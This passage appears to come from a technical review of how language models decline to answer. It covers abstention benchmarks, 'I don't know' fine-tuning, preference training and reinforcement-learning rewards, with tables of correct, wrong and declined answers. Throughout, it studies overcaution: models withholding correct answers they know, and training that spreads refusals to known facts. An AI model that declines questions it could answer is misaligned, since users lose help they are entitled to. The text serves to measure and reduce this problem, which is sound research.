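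The Astra card does not report the share of questions the model declined, which makes this improvement hard to interpret. Declining to answer produces no factual error, so a model's error rate can fall because it answers more accurately or because it abstains more. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), also complained that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

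### Models that decline half the questions

An older group of models has the highest abstention rates. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them on subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a database with about 118 million entries on subjects such as people, places and works. Each question asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. Each model received 150 questions in each of ten runs.

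A small language model first checks whether the reply is an abstention. If it isn't, a program compares the reply with the subject's Wikipedia description to see whether the model is describing the right thing at all. From the published rates one can work out how often each model declined, described the wrong thing, or described the right thing:

| Model | Declined | Described the wrong thing | Described the right thing |
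|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 7% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 7% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 14% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 22% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 59% | 39% |

Even among the stronger models, about 40% of the replies that passed this first check by describing the right thing still got one of the three facts wrong.

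Robertson and colleagues cite GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 as examples of over-abstention. The models declined 55.9%, 49.7% and 49.4% of questions, respectively. Without forced answers to the declined questions, these rates don't show that the models declined too often. Many Wikidata entries are obscure, so a model that declines half the questions may be right to do so.

The best available evidence on whether users miss correct answers when a model declines comes from comparing it with similar models that decline less. Llama 3.1 8B declined 31% of the questions and Gemma 2 9B only 3%, but they described the right thing equally often. If the two models have about the same knowledge, Llama's declining lost its users few correct answers.

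The same comparison looks worse for GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 mini, an earlier small OpenAI model with the same knowledge cut-off date, almost never declined and described the right thing 78% of the time, against 46% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini declined to answer in 50 of every 100 cases. If it has as much knowledge as GPT-4.1 mini, it could have described the right thing in about 32 of those 50, or 64%, which is high enough to justify answering at λ = 1 but not at λ = 3.

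This estimate is rough. GPT-5 mini may have less stored knowledge than GPT-4.1 mini. A vague guess might also pass as a correct description, because the question gives the subject's type or dates, and the check agreed with human judgment only 79% of the time. Still, unlike the 49.7% abstention rate, the estimate gives a reason to suspect over-abstention.

GPT-oss-20B declined more than half of the questions and still described the wrong thing in half of its attempts. Making it answer more often would probably add many errors, since it seems to know little about these subjects and to be poor at recognizing which ones it knows.

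The benchmark's scoring slightly favours such a model. An abstention earns one point out of three, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 1/3 and an error penalty of 0.5. GPT-oss-20B scored 29% overall after adjustment for difficulty, and about two thirds of that came from abstentions.

### Whether caution has to cost correct answers

Yona and colleagues plot the results of a range of models on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. The horizontal axis is accuracy on all questions, and the vertical axis is accuracy on only the questions a model attempts, which they call attempted accuracy. A model that never declines sits on the diagonal, because the two are equal. A model that learned to decline only the questions it would get wrong would move straight up, because its attempted accuracy would rise while its accuracy stayed the same. If it also declined questions it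 would get right, it would move left as well.

Most of the leading models in the plot are close to the diagonal, which means they rarely decline and make many errors. The models that decline often are further to the left. The top right corner, where a model would know nearly everything and make almost no mistakes, is empty. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that models cannot distinguish what they know from their errors well enough to be reliable without withholding correct answers.

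Google's newer results make that conclusion look less secure. On AA-Omniscience, attempted accuracy, excluding partly correct answers, rose from about 57% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to about 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Accuracy also rose, from 54% to 59%, even though the second version of the test is harder. On a plot like the one for SimpleQA Verified, the change would run almost straight up.

Carbon may still be declining many questions it could answer correctly. It probably has more knowledge than Gemini 3 Pro Preview had, which could hide the correct answers lost by declining. Even so, the results show that a developer can drastically cut errors from one generation to the next without reducing the number of correct answers users receive.

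### Questions that have no answer

The questions in these tests all have answers, but *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on over 35,000 that don't, for example because they rest on a false premise, omit necessary information or ask about something nobody knows. The models' usual mistake was to answer anyway. Reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before replying, made this worse, reducing abstention by 24% on average.

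Yona and colleagues suggest that training meant to improve a model's answers to hard problems rewards it for carrying a line of reasoning through to an answer, so it rationalizes a wrong answer instead of stopping. If so, this training could make the model less likely to detect that a problem has no solution.

Despite this effect, some reasoning models decline more often than non-reasoning models. In the tests by Robertson and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 declined 2.1% of questions, compared with 5.7% for the company's V3. But the two models that declined most, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-5 mini, are also reasoning models, while GPT-4.1, which is not, declined only 0.3%. Other parts of training can evidently outweigh the push towards answering.

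The two kinds of question also call for different abilities. To decline a question about an obscure painter, a model has to recognize that it has too little information about the painter. When a user asks for the right dose for a patient without giving the patient's weight, the model has to detect that omission in order to decline, however much it has learned about the drug. A model that does the first well may do the second badly, so developers need to test both.

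### Which models err in which direction

None of the results in this section include forced answers to the declined questions, so they cannot be used to calculate an over-abstention rate for any model. A rough check is possible for Gemini 4 Carbon, which left about 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer. At λ = 1, declining these questions as a group was a mistake only if Carbon would have got more than half of them right. That would have raised its accuracy to at least 77%, and the highest accuracy any model has reached on this test is 68%. Carbon was therefore probably right to decline the questions as a group, though they may include many that it could have answered reliably.

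Claude Fable 5.1 tends to guess. When it fails to give a correct answer on AA-Omniscience, it gives a wrong one about 69% of the time. That suits someone who wants as many correct answers as possible and can easily check them, but not a medical or legal reference tool, unless the developer filters out doubtful answers. GPT-5 guessed even more on SimpleQA in 2025, and we can't tell from OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra whether that has changed.

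The strongest evidence of over-abstention comes from GPT-5 mini on obscure subjects, but it depends on the assumption that GPT-5 mini knows about as much as GPT-4.1 mini. On questions with a false premise or missing information, the evidence suggests that models, especially reasoning models, tend to answer when they should decline.

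## Fine-tuning on "I don't know" and its spread to known facts

Refusal-aware instruction tuning trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. Zhang and colleagues published an early and widely copied version, R-Tuning, in 2024. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia but gives the wrong author for an obscure novel, the training data pairs the first question with "Canberra" and the second with "I don't know". Training is meant to link "I don't know" to whatever differs inside the model when it lacks an answer, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. Because "I don't know" is the target for thousands of unrelated questions, training can fit all of those pairs by making the phrase more probable for every question, and only the pairs with real answers counteract this.

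Later versions mostly changed how the labels were assigned. R-Tuning samples one answer per question, whereas Yang and colleagues sampled ten and applied a cut-off. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) still used the same basic method, applying it to models that answer using retrieved documents.

### How many correct answers the training cost

The clearest early evidence of this spread comes from Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model released in 2024. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* fine-tuned it on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, then tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches not used in training. For comparison, the paper also fine-tuned a copy on the same number of TriviaQA questions, each paired with the answer key's reply. Here "standard tuning"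 means the R-Tuning recipe, and "plain tuning" means training without any "I don't know" labels.

| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA: correct | Wrong | Declined | Natural Questions: correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% |
| Plain tuning | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% | 21.0% | 48.5% | 30.5% |
| Standard tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% |

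After standard tuning, the model lost about a third of its correct answers on TriviaQA and more than half on Natural Questions. Much of that loss comes from plain tuning, without the "I don't know" labels. Adding the labels reduced correct answers by a further 9.6 points on TriviaQA and 3.8 on Natural Questions, but it also reduced errors by 24.9 and 22.9 points, respectively. A developer who has to fine-tune the model anyway therefore gains from the labels whenever λ exceeds about 0.4. For a developer who could have left the model alone, standard tuning is worthwhile on TriviaQA only if λ exceeds about 1.07.

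Even the loss from plain tuning may be partly due to the prompt. The prompt for both tuned models included an instruction to say "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, while the original model's prompt did not. With the same instruction, the untuned model's share of correct answers also dropped, to 53.9% on TriviaQA and 31.1% on Natural Questions.

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, repeated the TriviaQA training with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was much milder, with 56.6% of TriviaQA questions answered correctly after standard tuning, against 60.0% after plain tuning. On Natural Questions, the model after standard tuning got 25.1% right and 74.9% wrong, so it declined no questions. Its correct answers still fell by 15 points, a loss that over-abstention can't explain. How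 far caution spreads evidently depends on the details of the training as well as on the labels.

Yang and colleagues measured the spread more directly, by counting the questions that Llama 2 13B Chat answered correctly before training but declined afterwards. They trained the model on 8,000 TriviaQA questions in four ways. "Absolute" uses the two kinds of target described above, with a cut-off of one correct answer in ten sampled answers. Two "confidence" methods add a confidence level to the known answers, one as a number ("I'm about 90% confident") and the other in words. "Multisample" turns each of the ten sampled answers into a separate training example.

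| Method | TriviaQA | Non-AmbigQA | PKQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 9.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Confidence as a number | 12.4% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Confidence in words | 10.7% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| Multisample | 15.9% | 24.4% | 9.4% |

The figures are over-conservativeness scores, so lower is better. Non-AmbigQA is the part of Natural Questions with a single clear answer, and PKQA is a set of easy questions that the model wrote for itself. When an instruction allowed the untuned model to decline, it scored 12.5% on TriviaQA, within the range of the trained versions. It scored only 5.0% and 1.5% on the other two sets, which were outside the training data, so all four kinds of training caused more over-caution on those sets than the instruction did.

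The PKQA scores exaggerate the harm, though. After Multisample training, 9.4% of replies contained an abstention phrase, but 96.2% contained the correct answer, so at least 5.6% contained both. At most 3.8% of replies withheld the correct answer, compared with at most 4.1% after Absolute training.

Caution also did not spread to every kind of task. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies to tasks such as summarization and creative writing on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 8.62 before training, 8.61 after training with confidence expressed in words, and 8.56 after Multisample training.

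The heaviest losses came from a stricter definition of knowledge. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) counted a TriviaQA question as known only if Llama 2 7B Chat answered it correctly ten times out of ten. By that standard, the model knew 45.05% of the test questions. After fine-tuning, it gave wrong answers to 6.0% of all questions, but it declined to answer 43% of the questions it had known (19.2% of all questions).

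A cut-off of ten out of ten teaches the model to decline questions it gets right nine times in ten, which makes sense only if wrong answers are extremely harmful. Some of the caution was therefore intended. But the 43% covers only questions that passed this strict test, so the training also failed by its own standard.

*Utilize the Flow* describes this experiment as lowering accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. But 45.05% is the share of questions that the model answered correctly every time, which is lower than its ordinary accuracy. The same model scored 54.0% in *Utilize the Flow*'s own test on TriviaQA, so the real fall was probably larger.

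### Similar questions with opposite labels

Suppose a model knows that the Danube flows through Vienna but names the wrong river for Bratislava. The two questions are nearly identical, and the model probably processes them in nearly the same way, but the fine-tuning target is "the Danube" for Vienna and "I don't know" for Bratislava. *Utilize the Flow* calls this a static conflict. Training on the Bratislava question also makes "I don't know" more probable for the Vienna question.

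To measure how common such pairs are, the paper represents each question by the list of numbers in the model's last hidden layer just before it replies. It compares two lists r by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The conflict rate for similar samples, or CRSS, is

CRSS = (number of questions i in D_idk for which max over j in D_van of cos(r_i, r_j) > τ_sim) / |D_idk|.

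CRSS is the share of questions labelled "I don't know" (D_idk) whose most similar question in the set that keeps its answers (D_van) has a similarity above a cut-off (τ_sim). If four unknown questions have closest matches at 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, a cut-off of 0.97 gives a CRSS of 50%. The paper found substantial conflict at 0.97 across its models and question sets.

A high CRSS shows that the labels conflict, but not that the conflict causes over-abstention. Multisample offers a rough test because it gives opposite labels to the same question. If the model gets a question right nine times out of ten, the question appears nine times with an answer and once with "I don't know". Multisample had the highest over-conservativeness score on all three question sets, as the static-conflict account predicts. But the extra caution may instead come from a higher effective cut-off for treating a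 question as known. A question that the model gets right three times in ten counts as known under Absolute, while most of its labels under Multisample are "I don't know".

The same reliance on similarity can make models miss errors that abstention should catch. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers based on real associations with the subject from those unconnected to it. "Calpurnia", in the Cleopatra example, is an association-based error, since she was Caesar's wife. Models trained to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unconnected errors, while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged, declined only 28% of questions that led to association-based errors. Training on association-based errors raised this to just 33% on new examples. Inside the model, these errors resemble known facts too closely, and vary too much, for it to learn a common pattern.

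### Labels that go out of date

The labels are based on which questions the model could answer before training, but fine-tuning changes this. The model may become able to answer a question during training that is still labeled "I don't know". *Utilize the Flow* calls this a dynamic conflict.

The paper fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions that the model already answered correctly with high confidence, which should add little new knowledge. It calls this rehearsal training. The paper then retested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, scoring each question by the probability the model gave to the correct option. Of the 5,175 questions that had scored below 0.5 before this training, 69% improved. On TriviaQA, where the score is the share of ten sampled answers that are correct, only about 12% of the low-scoring questions improved.

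The 69% figure counts any increase as an improvement, even from 0.10 to 0.11, so it does not mean the model learned to answer that share of those questions. The paper's counts also imply that only 13% of the MMLU questions that started at 0.5 or above improved. A model that had become less confident in all its choices would show much the same pattern, because probability would move from its top option to the others. The experiment makes it plausible that some labels are stale but does not show how many, and stale labels seem to be far less common on open-ended questions.

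### How one training example affects another question

Zhu and colleagues describe the spread in terms of gradients. A model's loss L on a question and reply is low when the model finds that reply probable. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing the parameters θ raises the loss fastest, and a training step moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way. If the step uses question x° with target y°, and η is the learning rate, the parameters change by −η∇L(x°, y°; θ). To a first approximation, the loss on a different question x^u with reply y^u then falls by

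I = η ⟨∇L(x°, y°; θ), ∇L(x^u, y^u; θ)⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large and positive when two gradients are long and point the same way. Zhu and colleagues call I the influence of the training example.

When a model is trained to reply "I don't know" to a question it can't answer, that example has a positive influence on a question it can answer if it makes the model more likely to decline that question too. On MMLU, the examples that best taught the model to decline other unknown questions also tended to push it hardest to decline known ones (correlation 0.886). Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-abstention can be reduced but not eliminated. The correlation supports this for fine-tuning small Llama models on these labels, but it doesn't rule out other training methods that would separate the two effects better.

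### The mix and order of the training data

The proportion of refusals in the training data matters too. In both papers' refusal-aware training sets, "I don't know" was the target for four questions out of five, even though the original Llama 3 8B answered two thirds of TriviaQA correctly. A model trained on such a set may learn that declining is the normal reply, which is true of the set. Because every refusal-aware version used this ratio, the experiments can't show how much of the loss it caused.

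Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on lists of known and unknown questions made for two other models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B. Llama then declined 61% and 81%, respectively, of the questions it had known before, compared with 43% when trained on its own list. The higher rates are partly due to the borrowed lists containing more "I don't know" labels. Still, a developer who downloads a ready-made set of "I don't know" examples risks teaching a model to decline questions it can answer.

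The order of training can also matter when a developer teaches both abstention and safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested both orders. Safety training followed by "I don't know" training substantially reduced correct answers and general ability. The reverse order preserved them and still produced both abstention and safety refusals.

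### Filtering the training examples

*Utilize the Flow* proposes CRaFT, a method for removing the conflicting labels. It first discards unknown questions whose scores rose during rehearsal training, since their labels may become outdated. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is the sum of p log p over the options, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and −log 4 when it spreads it evenly over four. For open-ended questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.

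The paper justifies the second step by arguing that correctness can jump between two almost identical internal states, while certainty changes smoothly. But the probability of the correct answer also changes smoothly. The jump appears when a cut-off turns that probability into a label, and a cut-off on certainty would also produce a jump. A better explanation is that the filter reduces conflict by keeping the extremes and discarding the middle.

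CRaFT, which is meant to fix over-abstention, raises the Truthful Helpfulness Score in all eight comparisons with standard tuning but gives fewer correct answers in seven of them. The next table shows the changes in percentage points, along with the error penalties at which CRaFT is the better choice. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and test | Change in correct | Change in wrong | CRaFT scores higher if |
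|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | −0.6 | −3.2 | λ > 0.19 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | −1.1 | −2.2 | λ > 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | −2.8 | −5.4 | λ > 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | −0.4 | −5.2 | λ > 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | −10.6 | −12.0 | λ > 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | −5.3 | −3.5 | λ > 1.51 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | −1.9 | −2.3 | λ > 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | +1.8 | +1.9 | λ < 0.95 |

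On MMLU, CRaFT made Llama 3 8B decline 37.1% of questions instead of 14.5%, so it does not cure over-abstention. The trade is good at λ = 3 but poor at λ = 0.5. CRaFT looks so strong here because the Truthful Helpfulness Score sets λ at about 2 in this case.

Filtering by certainty alone, the half of the method that doesn't discard questions that improved in rehearsal, produced more correct answers than standard tuning in all four open-ended comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, correct answers rose from 45.4% to 49.1% on TriviaQA and from 17.2% to 22.3% on Natural Questions, but errors also rose by 4.8 and 16.0 points, respectively. The same filter reduced correct answers in all four multiple-choice comparisons.

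Filtering may often make models more cautious because it discards the questions they answer with middling reliability. Zhu and colleagues varied which known questions went into the training set for their own method and tested Llama 3 8B on MMLU. The model got 50.4% right and 6.9% wrong when trained with the known questions it answered most reliably, 61.4% and 20.5% with a random selection of known questions, and 64.0% and 25.3% with the least reliable ones. A model that sees only its surest answers marked as known may learn to treat everything less sure as unknown. Developers can therefore roughly control caution by choosing which known examples to include. A random selection scores better than the surest examples when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one, is below about 0.8.

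*Stick to What You Know* (2026), which studies fine-tuning data matched to a model's knowledge, similarly found that the version that declined most often in its factuality tests also declined the most unanswerable questions, such as those about invented concepts. Declining such questions is useful where wrong answers are harmful, but a model can decline more of them by declining more questions of every kind.

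### Reweighting the examples

A gentler option is to keep the "I don't know" examples but give less weight to those most likely to affect known questions. Zhu and colleagues do this in the second half of their method, GRAIT. The first half picks the unknown questions whose gradients best match the average gradient for declining unknown questions. For each selected example, they then take the inner product of its gradient with the difference between two averages: the gradient for declining unknown questions minus the gradient for declining known ones. If the result is s, the example's weight in training is

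ω = exp(s/τ) / average of exp(s/τ) over the selected examples,

where τ = 0.05 controls how sharply the weights differ. An example gets a high weight if it teaches the model to decline unknown questions much more than known ones.

Adding the weights to GRAIT raised the share of correct answers in all eight combinations of model and test, by between 0.3 and 1.7 points, and barely changed the errors in most of them. The weights therefore reduce over-abstention slightly.

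The full GRAIT method still gives fewer correct answers than R-Tuning in all eight comparisons. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, the tradeoff is good, since correct answers fall by 1.3 points and errors by 10.0. On MMLU with the same model, correct answers fall by 13.5 points and errors by 14.7. The selection step causes most of these changes, and the weights recover only a few of the lost correct answers.

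### Adding the model's confidence

Yang and colleagues' confidence methods train the model to state how confident it is, rather than only to answer or say "I don't know". If the model got a question right in nine out of ten samples, its training target is the correct answer preceded by a statement of about 90% confidence. Questions it answers less reliably get targets with lower stated confidence.

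On the easy PKQA questions, expressing confidence in words cut the over-conservativeness score from 8.0% to 3.6% compared with Absolute. The model also declined 79.9% of the questions about 2023 scientific papers that it could not know, up from 34.2%. This suggests that the model got better at distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't, since a change in overall caution alone could not have improved both results. The results were more mixed on Non-AmbigQA, where the over-conservativeness score rose from 9.8% to 13.6% while the prudence score rose from 31.0% to 51.1%.

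Yang and colleagues graded only whether a reply contained an abstention phrase or the right answer, not whether its stated confidence was accurate. A model trained with this method may decline more sensibly but attach unreliable percentages to its answers.

### Training on preferences

In ordinary fine-tuning, a known question comes with a correct answer to imitate, and nothing marks "I don't know" as a bad reply to it. Preference training adds that information. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on half of their data, sampled its replies to the other half, and built pairs of better and worse replies:

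- For a known question, the correct answer is better and "I don't know" is worse.
- For an unknown question, "I don't know" is better and the model's wrong answer is worse.

They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They also kept some ordinary fine-tuning on the better replies, because with DPO alone the model sometimes could not produce the abstention sentence properly.

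| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA: correct | Unknown questions declined | Natural Questions: correct | Unknown questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 28.6% | 46.2% | 15.9% | 54.0% |
| With DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 20.9% | 45.6% |

All figures are shares of the whole test set. On TriviaQA, DPO recovered 10.7 points of correct answers, far more than reweighting did in the Llama experiments, but abstentions on questions the model did not know fell by 7.6 points. If each lost abstention became a wrong answer and nothing else changed, DPO would be the better choice up to a λ of about 1.4. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives a limit of about 0.6. DPO reduces over-abstention, but partly by making the model more likely to answer whether or not it knows the answer, and this accounts for more of DPO's effect outside the training set.

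Two other methods had similar effects on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues trained a second model to score replies and used it to pick the best of ten, which gave 38.4% correct. Using those scores as a reward in reinforcement learning gave 35.9%.

### Tracing abstention to particular training examples

Refusal-aware datasets contain "I don't know" by design, but ordinary fine-tuning data can also change how often a model abstains. Training-data attribution tries to find the examples responsible. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took 300 questions that a model should decline and let f be its average log-probability of giving an abstaining reply to them. For each training example z, they estimated

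I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

which predicts how f would change if z counted slightly more in training. This resembles the influence formula in GRAIT, with an added matrix H for the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how firmly the rest of the data holds each parameter in place.

The highest-scoring examples should strengthen abstention, and the lowest-scoring ones should weaken it. In one high-scoring example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply explains that she is fictional. In a low-scoring one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply compares them at length.

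Luo and colleagues used influence scores to choose which training examples to change, then retrained the models. When they replaced the replies in 2.5% of the training examples with abstentions, all four models declined more of the unanswerable questions. Rewriting the replies to encourage answering had the opposite effect. Deleting the examples that pushed the models the wrong way, or counting the helpful ones twice, had no reliable effect.

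Abstention also spread to questions the model should have answered in this case. After Luo and colleagues rewrote the lowest-scoring examples, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 declined 63.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 46.9%. But its precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. These figures imply that inappropriate abstentions roughly doubled. Precision fell below the baseline for every model, whether the rewritten examples came from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Luo and colleagues describe the drawback as minor, and OLMo 2's overall accuracy in choosing whether to answer or abstain stayed almost the same. However, that is a good result only if abstaining when the model should answer is as bad as answering when it should abstain.

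These results suggest that a developer with an over-cautious model should rewrite suspect training replies instead of just deleting them, but nobody has yet confirmed this for facts the model knows. Luo and colleagues tested the answer-encouraging replies on questions the models should decline, so the experiment doesn't show whether those replies would also recover correct answers that a model had been withholding.

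### Changing abstention with one example

Li and Gu went further and changed a model's abstention with ten training steps on a single maths problem. The problem asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it. The method uses two copies of the same model. One is instructed to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it isn't, and its parameters never change. The other gets only the problem. At each step, the second copy writes 32 attempts, and training moves its word-by-word predictions closer to those of the instructed copy.

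Alibaba's Qwen3 4B abstained on 47.0% of unanswerable test questions before this training and 86.1% after it, but its abstention rate on answerable questions also rose, to 3.2%, as described earlier. For Qwen3 8B, abstention rose from 47.8% to 85.9% on unanswerable questions and from 0 to 2.6% on answerable ones. The test covered history and graduate-level science as well as mathematics.

Li and Gu found that the gain depended on the missing information. It disappeared when they restored the sentence with the initial rate and trained on the now solvable problem. A prompt that asked for an answer to "a general question" without supplying one raised correct abstention to 76.2% and false abstention to only 0.6%. Some other unsolvable problems caused false abstention of nearly 7%, so the false abstention rate depends strongly on the choice of example.

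Training on one example can have a large effect because the model could already detect missing premises, and the training mostly taught it to act on what it detected. Before training, Qwen3 4B often noted in its reasoning that a premise was missing, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5% of them.

Gaps in factual knowledge are harder to handle, because a model may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong. Li and Gu warn that the method may not help with such errors. They also found that longer training gradually increased false abstention on difficult science questions, where a real lack of knowledge resembles a missing premise. The model may therefore have learned from the example to be cautious about difficult questions as well as those with missing information.

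### Larger and newer models

The best evidence on model size comes from three versions of Llama 2, a model family from 2023. After Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned each version on its own list, the 7-billion-parameter version declined questions it knew in 19.2% of the test, compared with 17.5% for the 13-billion version and 10.8% for the 70-billion version. The drop is steeper as a share of known questions, because larger models also know more. The smallest model declined 43% of the questions it knew and the largest roughly 16%, assuming that nearly all of the largest model's correct answers were to questions on its known list.

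This trend is encouraging, but even the largest version declined about one known question in six, and it is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The 2026 experiments don't show how those leading models would behave, since all their results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Li and Gu list frontier-scale models as untested. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience show that a large model can abstain often and still give more correct answers than its predecessor, but test scores don't show which training method produced that result.

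Anyone fine-tuning a current open model on "I don't know" should therefore expect some spread to known facts and measure it on that model. The most useful checks are a forced-answer test on subjects outside the training data and a comparison with a copy trained on the same questions without the abstention labels.

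## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

Refusal-aware fine-tuning fixes its labels before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning the incentive to abstain can change as the model improves. TruthRL (Wei et al., 2025) gives a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the familiar scoring rule with λ = 1, so abstaining has the higher expected score when the model's chance of being right is below 0.5.

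*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, the standard fine-tuning recipe, using training questions from the same benchmark. On five of the six question sets reported in detail, Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers after TruthRL than after R-Tuning. On FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change, the model answered 54% of questions correctly after TruthRL and 40% after R-Tuning. For Qwen3 8B, the two methods were nearly equal on most sets.

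Training on rewards can also fail, and some runs end with a model that abstains on everything. The experiments described below used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on short factual questions, maths or logic puzzles. The exact penalties at which training failed may therefore not apply to much larger models.

### One group of eight replies

TruthRL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

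Suppose a model replies to one question eight times, with four correct answers, one wrong answer and three abstentions. Here are the advantages at two penalties:

| Reply | Number | Reward, λ = 1 | Advantage | Reward, λ = 9.4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1 | +0.625 | 1 | +1.675 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | −1.375 | −9.4 | −8.725 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | +0.675 |
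| Group average | | 0.375 | | −0.675 | |

At λ = 1, the five attempts have an average advantage of +0.225, so training pushes the model towards answering. At λ = 9.4, their average advantage is −0.405. Each correct answer still has a positive advantage, but the wrong answer's negative advantage outweighs all four combined, so training pushes the model towards abstaining.

The same calculation works for any group. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed and V = p − λ(1 − p) their average reward. If k of the n replies are abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of −V(n − k)/n, and the attempts have an average advantage of Vk/n. Training therefore favours answering when V is positive, which again means p > λ/(1 + λ). In the example p is 0.8, so training favours answering at λ = 1, where the threshold is 0.5, and abstaining at λ = 9.4, where the threshold is 0.90.

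### TIAR's adaptive reward

Pan and colleagues wanted the reward for abstaining to depend on how hard the question is for the model. At λ = 1, a model that abstains avoids an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1 and gives up an expected gain of p × 1. They set the reward for abstaining to the difference:

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

Abstaining then earns 1 on a question the model always gets wrong, 0 on one it gets right half the time, and −1 on one it always gets right.

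The new reward does not move the threshold. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better by (1 − 2p) − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − 2p) under the new reward and by 1 − 2p under TruthRL. Both expressions change sign at p = 0.5. The new reward therefore doubles the incentive to abstain below that threshold and to answer above it, so an unnecessary "I don't know" on an easy question is penalized more heavily. A developer who needs a threshold of 0.75 still has to change λ.

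Putting the new reward directly into GRPO also changes the group average against which every reply is judged. GRPO as Pan and colleagues use it then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a hard question with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.98 under TruthRL. If abstaining earns 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, that advantage falls to 1.34, so the model learns less from its rare success. When Pan and colleagues tested this version, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

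TIAR avoids the problem by first calculating advantages from TruthRL's rewards, then adding 1 − 2p to the advantages of abstentions only. In the first group, where p is 0.8, this lowers an abstention's advantage from −0.54 to −1.14 and leaves the advantages of attempts unchanged.

TIAR's measured benefit over TruthRL is small. With Llama, its accuracy across AbstentionBench was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for TruthRL. Its abstention F1, which combines the precision and recall of abstentions, was higher on 17 of the 31 question sets. Each result comes from a single run of 20 training steps on 656 questions. Scaling the adjustment by 0.3 gave much worse results than scaling it by 0.5 or leaving it out, which suggests that runs vary too much to detect a small gain. The scores also do not measure the change in wrong answers.

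### When answering stops

The collapse at a penalty of 9.4 described earlier comes from an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, which also tested milder penalties. Before training, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right on 70.1% of the problems it attempted. Answering everything therefore earned 0.701 − 0.299λ per problem, which is zero at λ = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. Above this critical penalty, a model that never answers scores higher than one that always does. The runs lasted 100 steps:

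| Penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Runs | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.87 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
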